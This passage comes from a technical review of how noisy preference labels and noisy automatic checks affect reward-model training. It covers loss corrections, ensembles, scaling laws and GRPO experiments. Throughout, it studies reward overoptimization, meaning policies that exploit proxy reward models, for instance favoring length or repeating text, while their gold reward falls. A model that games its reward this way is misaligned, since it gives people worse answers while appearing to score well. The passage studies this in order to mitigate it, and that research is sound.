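| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The results at 25 percent matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but the score on RewardBench fell by 4 points. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as matching the baseline.

In the other experiment, they moved labels one grade up or down. RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, even when they moved every label. They call this systematic noise and say that the learned boundaries absorb it. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the noise didn't favor either response. A one-grade move can also turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The experiment shows that the method tolerates imprecise grades, but it doesn't test a bias, such as annotators who always give the longer response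 an extra grade.

Small differences between these runs may also be chance. The score on RewardBench's Reasoning section rose from 72.6 to 88.1 percent when the share of moved labels increased from 75 to 100 percent, and more noise is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

### Which pairs get the wrong labels

Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. The first used the Bradley–Terry formula to set the probability of each label, after dividing the difference in gold rewards by a constant that controls the amount of noise. For the Reddit summaries, a constant of 1.75 gave an overall noise rate of 30 percent. At that setting, a pair whose gold rewards differ by 0.5 gets the wrong label 43 percent of the time, and a pair that differs by 5 gets it about 5 percent of the time. The second added a separate random error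 to each response's gold reward before comparing the two responses.

All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same overall rate, but the researchers could filter some out better than others. When the noise fell on close pairs, dropping pairs with small gold reward differences removed many wrong labels and improved the policy, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help against uniform flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. The filter would be less effective for real developers, who don't have the gold reward that the researchers used to decide which pairs were close.

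None of these experiments made flips depend on a feature of the text, such as length, and doing so could produce quite different results. Suppose the shorter edit is better in half of all pairs and the longer edit in the other half. If annotators like long edits, they might label every pair correctly when the longer edit is better but mislabel 60 percent of pairs when the shorter one is better, which makes 30 percent of all labels wrong.

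| Pattern of errors, 30% of labels wrong | Measured accuracy with unlimited data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 70% | 100% |
| Errors that favor the longer edit | 80% | 50% |

With uniform flips, most labels for every pair are still correct, so a reward model can learn the correct order. If the errors favor length instead, most annotators prefer the longer edit in every pair. The reward model learns to prefer longer edits, which is right half the time, and a policy trained against it will write longer and longer edits. The reward model's measured accuracy is higher than with uniform flips because annotators make the same mistake in the test labels.

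Human labels probably combine noise on close pairs with errors that depend on features of the answers, such as annotators' shared liking for long, confident or flattering ones. Flipping every label with equal probability is too simple a model of this, because researchers in OpenAI's summarization project disagreed more often when both summaries came from the same policy. The noise may be only moderately concentrated on close pairs, though, since majority votes in that project helped about as much as they would if all pairs were equally noisy. Most experiments flip labels uniformly and leave out errors that depend on features, so they probably make preference training look more robust than it is.

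### Correcting the loss

If developers know the flip rate, they can adjust the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues do this in robust DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − p) × loss on the recorded label − p × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2p)

Suppose the short edit is the correct choice, 25 percent of labels are flipped, and the model currently gives the short edit an 80 percent chance of winning. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label favors the short edit and 1.61 if it favors the long one. The corrected losses are

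label favors the short edit: (0.75 × 0.22 − 0.25 × 1.61) / 0.5 = −0.47

label favors the long edit: (0.75 × 1.61 − 0.25 × 0.22) / 0.5 = 2.30

Three-quarters of the labels favor the short edit, so the average loss is 0.75 × (−0.47) + 0.25 × 2.30, or 0.22, the same as a correct label would have given. The correction therefore also undoes the shrinkage of the score differences. But each individual loss is now either −0.47 or 2.30, instead of 0.22 or 1.61, so it takes more labels for the errors to cancel.

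Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the loss on the reversed label, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. Adding it makes the model more cautious but shrinks the score differences further.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40 percent of the labels. The average gold reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. When they trained a reward model first and then used PPO, the correction raised the average gold reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

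They also tried the method on Anthropic's dialogues without adding flips. The true flip rate was unknown, so they tested several values and found that 10 percent worked best. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO raised the win rate by 51 percent over the starting model's, while ordinary DPO raised it by 46 percent.

The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped and that developers know or can estimate that chance. It can't fix errors that favor length, because it treats wrong labels as equally likely on short and long edits.

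### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the need to know the flip rate. A loss is symmetric if the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same number. One example is the sigmoid loss, which is simply the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator rejected:

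sigmoid loss = 1 − P(the chosen response is preferred)

If the model gives the short edit an 80 percent chance, the loss is 0.2 for a label that favors it and 0.8 for one that favors the long edit, which add up to 1. With a flip rate of p, the average loss is

(1 − p) × loss + p × (1 − loss) = p + (1 − 2p) × loss

Flips therefore add the same constant to every model's loss and shrink the differences between models, but the model with the lowest loss on clean labels still has the lowest loss on noisy ones. The sigmoid loss also can't exceed 1, so a single wrong label on a clear pair has limited influence, whereas the ordinary loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the response that the label rejects.

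Symmetric losses recover the order of responses but not the size of the score differences, so a reward model trained with one can't reproduce an 80 percent vote share. The size of those differences also matters under a KL penalty.

Nishimori and colleagues first trained small image models to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the ordinary loss gave an accuracy of 66 percent and the sigmoid loss 81 percent. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o mini compared the trained model's responses with reference responses, which gave these win rates:

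| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% added | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss had an advantage of 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback when 40 percent of the labels were flipped. About half of that advantage was present without added flips. The original labels may have been noisy enough for the loss to help, or the loss may have some other benefit.

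Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, although the researchers gave it the exact rate of added flips. Its guarantee holds on average, and 20,000 labels may have been too few. With 40 percent of them flipped, 20,000 labels are only about as informative as 800 clean ones. Sentiment in movie reviews is much easier to learn from a small sample than helpfulness is.

These win rates also fell far less than those Gao and colleagues reported, probably because Llama was already a capable chatbot and likely beat many of the reference responses before preference training. Gao and colleagues compared each policy with its own starting point, which isolates the effect of the labels.

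Nishimori and colleagues extend their proof to errors that depend on which position holds the better response. If annotators tend to pick the first response, shuffling the order makes the errors equivalent to uniform flips. They apply the same argument to annotators who always favor GPT-4 over a weaker model. But that bias depends on the text, so a reward model could learn to reward GPT-4's style. These annotators would also have a 100 percent error rate on pairs where the weaker model did better, and the proof requires a rate below 50 percent. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators mislabel similar responses more often, which their theory doesn't cover.

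### Leaving out suspicious labels

Pan and colleagues, who estimated noise rates with Cleanlab, developed a method called SelectiveRM that ignores labels that don't fit their surroundings. It works on ratings of single responses and repeats these steps during training:

1. A fixed language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. The reward model predicts a rating for each response.
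3. An algorithm matches recorded labels with predictions. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.
4. The algorithm makes only the cheapest matches, up to a set share of the data. If developers think 20 percent of the labels are wrong, they set the share to about 80 percent.
5. The reward model learns from the matched labels and ignores the rest.

The researchers flipped training labels in three datasets and measured the error on unflipped test labels. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The strongest of the 15 other noise-handling methods came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Policies trained against the resulting reward models were slightly safer. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the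 safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.953 to 0.965 for Llama 2 7B.

SelectiveRM assumes that a correct label agrees with the labels of similar responses. This works for careless mistakes, which are scattered. But if annotators consistently overrate long answers, the wrong labels agree with one another, and the method may discard the few correct ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail when noise resembles the pattern of clean labels.

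### Using a few checked labels

Errors that follow a pattern are easier to find when some labels are known to be correct. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of checked labels to estimate a separate error rate for each response. Its labels are also judgments of single responses, such as likes, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

For each response, a model estimates μ, the chance that annotators mark it bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that they mark it good if it is bad. It then converts each recorded label r into an estimate of the true one:

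estimated label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3 for a long, confident answer. A recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. If the answer is good, annotators record a 1 nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1. If it is bad, they record a 1 three times in ten, so the average is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0. These averages match the true labels, which are 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.

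To set the error rates, the model adjusts μ and ν until the estimated labels match those of similar responses in the checked set. The reward model then trains on all the labels with a corrected loss like that of robust DPO, but with different error rates for each response. Pan and colleagues report that this method beat other methods for handling noise and improved the policies trained afterwards.

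Unlike the other corrections, this one could in principle remove a bias toward length, because the checked labels would show that annotators mark too many bad long answers as good. The checked labels must be correct and cover the kinds of responses in the full dataset, and μ and ν must add up to less than 1. If the checkers share the annotators' bias, the method will treat biased labels as correct.

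Skywork-Reward-V2 used a similar idea to curate millions of preference pairs. Humans checked a small number of pairs, and AI judges extended those checks to the rest of the data. The most careful human checks raised the average benchmark score by about 3 points.

This approach doesn't require a known flip rate or evenly spread errors, but it assumes that the AI judges apply the human corrections correctly to new pairs. Any bias the judges share with the annotators, such as a preference for long answers, would remain in all 26 million pairs.

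## Experiments with simulated annotators: gold reward as optimization pressure rises

To see whether a policy peaked and then got worse, researchers have to measure its gold reward at many levels of optimization pressure, not just at the end of training. They have done this almost entirely with simulated annotators. In these experiments, the gold reward can fall even when every label is correct, but flipped labels make it peak earlier and at a lower value.

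### Why a reward model stands in for people

Plotting gold reward against optimization pressure takes more judgments than people can supply. For one best-of-n experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated and scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid people 25 cents per comparison. At that rate, 12.5 million human judgments would have cost more than $3 million.

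A gold reward model also gives the same response the same score every time, so researchers know the correct label for each pair and can add as much noise as they like.

Replacing human annotators with a gold reward model leaves out some of the most important problems with human labels. The gold model was trained on people's choices, and the experiment treats its scores as the truth, so if it overrates long answers, long answers count as good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as the main limitation of their 2022 study, which covers the gap between the reward model and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may learn another model's preferences more easily than people's.

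### The curves with noiseless labels

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses and always chose the one it scored higher, so the labels had no noise. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels and optimized a policy against each.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold reward closely:

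best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's average reward is set to zero. The constant α determines how steeply the reward rises, and β determines how strongly the curve bends back down. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

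The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the curve's height is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 150 samples.

| α | β | KL at the peak | Samples at the peak | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | about 6 | 0.50 |
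| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | about 6 | 0.25 |

Doubling β and halving α move the peak to the same place, but the peak is twice as high after doubling β as after halving α.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd. Relative to the peak, it also declines more gradually than for best-of-n, returning to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence instead of 4 times.

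Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as different kinds of error. They link α to the loss in the Gaussian model, where selecting for a high score also selects for luck. That loss slows the rise but can't cause a decline. They attribute β mostly to the proxy's mistakes on responses unlike those it trained on. (Heavy-tailed error could also bend the curve down.)

Average gold reward changes smoothly as optimization increases, but gold reward on an individual prompt does not. In one example, the prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 samples from the policy, the answer that scored highest under a small proxy was "A sponge". Among 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward than the sponge and a much lower gold reward. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge.

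### What larger models and more labels change

Gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies. In best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size and only β fell as the proxy grew, so using a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline in gold reward.

More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Reusing the same labels helped less than adding new ones. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 from guessing, while one pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

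The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early. Training ended at a lower KL divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

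These results suggest that label noise should lower the peak in gold reward and make it come earlier, as a smaller dataset does. A dataset with randomly flipped labels is only as informative as a smaller clean one.

### Flips bring the decline into view

Dubois and colleagues built a cheap simulation of human feedback and found that it behaved realistically only after they added noise. They created 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models. For training, they replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, which reversed a quarter of all labels. The policy and reward model both started from LLaMA 7B, and the labels covered 10,000 instructions.

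With labels from one GPT-4 prompt and no added noise, responses kept improving as best-of-n went up to 1,024 samples. The pool of 13 annotators gave the same result, so disagreement between annotators didn't cause a decline. Flipping some of the labels did cause one, even with the single GPT-4 annotator. The flip rates tested were 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent. The decline first appeared at 25 percent and was generally worse at higher rates.

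The 25 percent figure isn't a general threshold. At 17.5 percent the peak may lie beyond 1,024 samples, and a larger dataset could probably tolerate more noise. The rule that flips multiply the labels needed by 1/(1 − 2p)² makes 10,000 labels equivalent to about 4,200 clean ones at a flip rate of 17.5 percent, 2,500 at 25 percent and 900 at 35 percent. Comparing the 25 percent run with one trained on 2,500 clean labels would show whether flips do any harm beyond shrinking the effective dataset.

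With flips, the simulated annotators were also noisier than the people they imitated. A held-out vote disagreed with the majority of three others 43 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent among people. Without flips, the simulated pool disagreed 26 percent of the time, and the single GPT-4 annotator disagreed 10 percent of the time.

Coste and colleagues found a similar contrast with smaller models. Their gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human labels. Coste and colleagues used this model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then made a second copy of the dataset with 25 percent of the labels flipped. They trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Best-of-n overoptimization was hard to observe without flipped labels, even at 12,500 samples, although some individual proxies showed it. With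 flipped labels, the gold reward rose and then clearly fell.

The proxies had validation accuracies of 60 to 75 percent, about the same as reward models trained on human labels. A proxy that scores 70 percent misranks three pairs in ten if the validation labels are clean. If those labels contain the same flips as the training labels, the highest possible score is 75 percent, and a score of 70 percent corresponds to 90 percent accuracy on clean labels.

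Validation loss was a poor predictor of which proxies would overoptimize. Among five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on the same unflipped labels, the one with the highest loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss are equally robust. That relationship may hold on average across very different datasets and sizes, but validation loss didn't help to choose among similar proxies.

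### Ensembles

The main purpose of Coste and colleagues was to test a remedy. They trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a penalty, λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five proxies score a sound edit of the job application 1.4, 1.5, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.4. A second edit opens with a question, which one proxy overrates, and its scores are 4.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The second edit has the higher mean (1.6 against 1.4), but the sound edit has the higher minimum (1.3 against 0.9) and the higher score after a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 is subtracted from the mean (1.40 against 0.87).

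With 12,500 samples and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward above the single proxies' average by up to about 30 percent when no labels were flipped and up to about 75 percent when some were. The two conservative methods, which use the lowest score or the variance penalty, showed no decline. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

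These percentages exaggerate how much more ensembles help under noise. A single proxy trained on flipped labels ends with a lower gold reward, so the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of it. The percentages also come from the end of the curve, after the single proxies have declined, and stopping at the peak would have narrowed the gap. In prompt-by-prompt comparisons of responses, the ensemble with the variance penalty beat single proxies 57.2 percent of the time without flipped labels and 58.2 percent with them.

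The advantage was clearer in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and a single proxy, stopping the decline required a KL penalty of 0.2, which also eliminated much of the improvement. Conservative ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01 and kept almost all of the improvement. Without any penalty, they reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. The results were similar with 35 percent of labels flipped.

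Flipped labels made the variance between the five proxies' scores much higher from the start. When the policy optimized the mean score, this variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial level, because the policy found responses that only some of the proxies scored too highly. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20 percent.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. These five proxies learned from the same flipped labels, so they differed only in how they fit those labels. If annotators had favored long answers, all five proxies would have learned to favor them too.

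When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single proxy named the right one but then kept repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policies trained against conservative ensembles stayed readable, but two of them got the location wrong. The airport is about 15 miles south of the city, but one policy put it 43 miles away and another put it 70 miles east.

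### How the best attainable gain depends on labels and KL

None of these experiments gives a rule for how far to optimize with a given number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

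The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so optimizing further doesn't help once K exceeds about log M, and more labels don't help while K is well below it.

The proof uses a simplified world. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. No policy can then gain more than

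σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The starting policy picks responses without regard to their reward, and the rewards of those responses are normally distributed. Raising their average by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), so keeping the KL divergence at or below K limits the gain to σ√(2K).

M imposes a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. About 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt, and the labels give no information about any others. Even perfect knowledge of those relevant responses would only let the policy choose the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. The average value of that best draw grows as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

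To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. For 100 responses, this requires 4,950 comparisons. They then rank the responses by the share of comparisons each wins. For a new prompt, the policy draws about e^K relevant responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one, which keeps the KL divergence within K.

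### Where noise enters the theorem

Neither upper limit depends on whether the labels are correct, so noise leaves both unchanged. It affects only the guarantee of what a policy can achieve. Aouad and colleagues assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale s, where a larger s means that labels depend less on the difference in reward. The guarantee is then

gain ≥ c × σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}

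where the constant c depends only on s/σ. A good response may lose some comparisons it should have won, but with 100 responses its rank depends on 99 comparisons, and the mistakes partly cancel. As M and K grow, the loss from noise becomes negligible and the guarantee approaches the one for correct labels.

The proof doesn't establish that this happens at realistic sizes. When s equals σ, a little over a quarter of the labels are wrong. At that noise level, the proof's upper bound on the loss stays above one standard deviation of the gold reward until the comparisons cover about 10³⁵ responses. The true loss is surely much smaller, but measuring it requires an experiment.

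The theorem also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. Its ideal proxy gives each response the average gold reward that the labels imply. Extra optimization of this proxy is useless in the theorem, but it never lowers the expected gold reward. Real proxies are worse than this ideal, especially on unusual responses.

Aouad and colleagues nevertheless use it to recommend that K grow as log M. Each doubling of the labels then allows another 0.69 of KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, where KL is close to log n − 1, the number of samples can therefore grow in proportion to the number of labels.

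The rule can be extended to flipped labels, although the theorem doesn't cover this extension. If a dataset with 25 percent of its labels flipped is worth a quarter as many clean labels, the budget should shrink by log 4, or about 1.4, and best-of-n should use a quarter as many samples. With 300,000 labels, √log M would fall by only 6 percent. In a large dataset, random noise should therefore reduce the gold reward only slightly, as long as developers stop optimizing near the peak. Coste and colleagues saw much larger losses because they measured the gold reward well past the peak.

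### Testing the rule with a third of the labels changed

Aouad and colleagues ran a test with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they selected among n responses (up to 8,192) to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n. They also reweighted the same responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

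In the noisy version, labels were drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, so 33.6 percent of them differed from the noiseless labels, mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. For best-of-n sampling, the table gives R², the share of the variation in peak reward that each formula explains.

| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
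| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |

Across both methods, the fit of √log M to the noisy results was between 0.947 and 0.963. The team suspects that noisy labels follow the rule closely only in larger datasets. The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but each fit uses only ten points, and log M fits the noisy results about as well as √log M. Over this range, √log M rises by 40 percent and log M doubles, but both formulas can fit the same gentle curve because each has a free intercept and slope.

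Noise could have done harm despite the good fit, because R² measures how closely the peaks follow a curve of a given shape and would be the same if noise had halved every peak. The researchers also found the peaks by using the gold reward to choose the best n, which developers can't do. They didn't test noisy labels with the 4-billion-parameter proxy, and they leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

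### Fresh labels in each round

Developers can also use iterated training, in which annotators compare the latest policy's responses and developers retrain the reward model on the new labels, then optimize the policy again. This should correct the reward model's errors on the kinds of responses the policy has started to write.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, the gold reward rises by βd log k. This estimate is optimistic, because it implies that the peak gold reward and the distance at which it occurs both become k times as large. They warned that the pattern must break down at some number of rounds.

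Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with the same 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that Coste and colleagues used. Each round added noiseless labels for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that point, but the gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

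Pooling the labels from every round and restarting the policy from its original version each time worked best. Pooling probably helped partly by adding data, since the first round's 1,000 prompts are few by the standard of Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes, worked worst. Once a policy had overoptimized, its responses became less varied, and it couldn't recover when trained with later reward models. The average gold reward with this method never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

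Wolf and colleagues used no flipped labels, so their results don't show how much noise iteration can correct.

### A reward model built from a few features

A different remedy changes the reward model itself. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, break the score into hidden features:

reward = the sum, over features k, of θₖ × Φₖ

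θₖ is how strongly feature k appears in a response, and Φₖ is the feature's weight, which is the same for every response. Neither can be negative. The method learns a probability distribution for each instead of a single value, and training pushes most of these values toward zero. An accidental pattern in the labels therefore gets its own weight only if it is useful enough to overcome that push.

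The researchers flipped 25 percent of 40,000 training labels and compared their model with an ordinary reward model built from the same language model. The table shows both models' accuracy on held-out preferences from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

| Base model | Labels flipped | Held-out: ordinary | Held-out: sparse | RewardBench: ordinary | RewardBench: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
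| Gemma 2B | 0% | 68.8% | 74.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 25% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 74.5% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 67.5% | 80.6% |

On held-out preferences, the sparse model had most of its advantage even without flipped labels. For Gemma 2B, the advantage was 5.4 points without flips and 5.8 with them. The large gap in the last row is the best evidence of resistance to noise, but the gap is only 3.1 points in the same comparison with 400,000 labels. The sparse model's learning rate was also five times the ordinary model's, which may account for some of the difference.

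Duan and colleagues also plotted best-of-n curves for up to 405 samples. Of the three reward models they compared, the ordinary one gave its selected responses the highest proxy rewards, but those responses had the lowest gold rewards. The sparse model's gold reward rose along with its proxy reward. These curves come from the experiments without flipped labels, so the evidence that the method tolerates noise covers accuracy but not overoptimization.

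The sparse model also relied less on length. On hard pairs from RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. Relying on length is a persistent error that a policy could exploit, and random label flips don't produce it.

### Height, peak and decline

The best-supported effect of label noise is that gold reward peaks at lower optimization pressure. In experiments by Dubois and colleagues, when some labels were flipped, best-of-n worked best with about 16 samples, a KL divergence of 1.8. Without flips, responses were still improving at 1,024 samples, a KL divergence of 5.9.

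Noise also lowers the peak gold reward, but how much depends on the amount of data. Ten thousand labels with a quarter flipped may be equivalent to too few clean labels to train a robust proxy. With hundreds of thousands of labels, noise could lower the peak by only a few percent, if the theory of Aouad and colleagues holds for real proxies.

How noise affects the speed of the decline is less certain. Higher flip rates gave lower rewards at large n, but this could be due to an earlier peak rather than a faster decline. Fitting α and β separately to curves from clean and noisy labels would distinguish these explanations. Best-of-n is the better method for this test because it isn't affected by the way flips shrink the scores.

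Researchers have seen the decline with human labels but haven't isolated its cause. When Dubois and colleagues used people for both the training labels and the final judgments, win rates rose and then fell, much as they did in the noisy simulation. Researchers can't set the flip rate of human annotators, so the closest equivalent would be to train one reward model on single votes and another on majority votes for the same pairs, then compare their win-rate curves.

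Even that would test only the noise that voting removes. The flips in these experiments favor no particular kind of response, but people in *AlpacaFarm* chose the longer answer 62 percent of the time. If they overrate length, a curve based on their votes could keep rising while the answers got worse.

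## Experiments with noisy automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct, for example by running code against unit tests or comparing a math answer with a reference answer. Developers use the result as a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Tasks with automatic checks allow a cleaner test of noise than human preferences do. The experiments with gold reward models used another model's scores as the truth. On an arithmetic problem, researchers know the right answer, so they can add errors of any kind to the reward, train a policy on it, and measure exactly how often the policy is right.

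A check's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. If these rates differ, the check's overall error rate depends on how often the policy is right. With a false-positive rate of 20 percent and a false-negative rate of 10 percent, a check misjudges 19 percent of the responses from a policy that is right one time in ten, but only 11 percent from a policy that is right nine times in ten.

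### The condition for learning

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and the check assigns each response a reward. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

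Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what errors in the check do to this process. Write FP and FN for the two error rates. A right response earns an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

In the example above, right responses earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.7. When J is above zero, right responses have the higher average advantage and the policy improves. At zero, the reward carries no information, and below zero, wrong responses earn more and the policy gets worse. If the check misjudges right and wrong responses at the same rate p, then J = 1 − 2p, so flipping 25 percent of the rewards gives J = 0.5. Randomly flipping preference labels shrinks the margin of the vote by the same factor, 1 − 2p.

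J also affects the speed of learning. Let w be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are wrong. In the simplest version of the analysis,

rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If J is positive, w falls toward zero however noisy the check is. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning and not its "fate". They estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps. By their formula, that is right for 25 percent flips when half of the responses are wrong. When only 5 percent are wrong, the flips also widen the spread of the rewards, and learning slows to about a quarter of its normal speed.

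This result depends on the assumptions that the noise is redrawn and that the chance of error depends only on whether the response is right. The analysis follows averages over many samples, so it leaves out sampling error, which is why noisy preference labels need so much more data. It also leaves out the KL penalty. When Rad and colleagues add one, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more wrong responses there, however long training lasts.

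To test the condition, they trained Qwen2.5-3B without a KL penalty on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
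| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the prediction in every case, but the speed did not. At J = −0.1, the policy should have gotten worse slowly, but it collapsed. Rad and colleagues suggest that the policy began to write responses over the length limit. These automatically earned zero, which would have added more false negatives.

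In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula accounts for this. On a problem where 87 percent of the responses are wrong, it predicts learning more than twice as fast with the false negatives, because they make rewards rare, so each reward stands out within the group. It predicts the reverse once most responses are right, so false positives may not always be more harmful. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

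### "Good enough" or "destructive"

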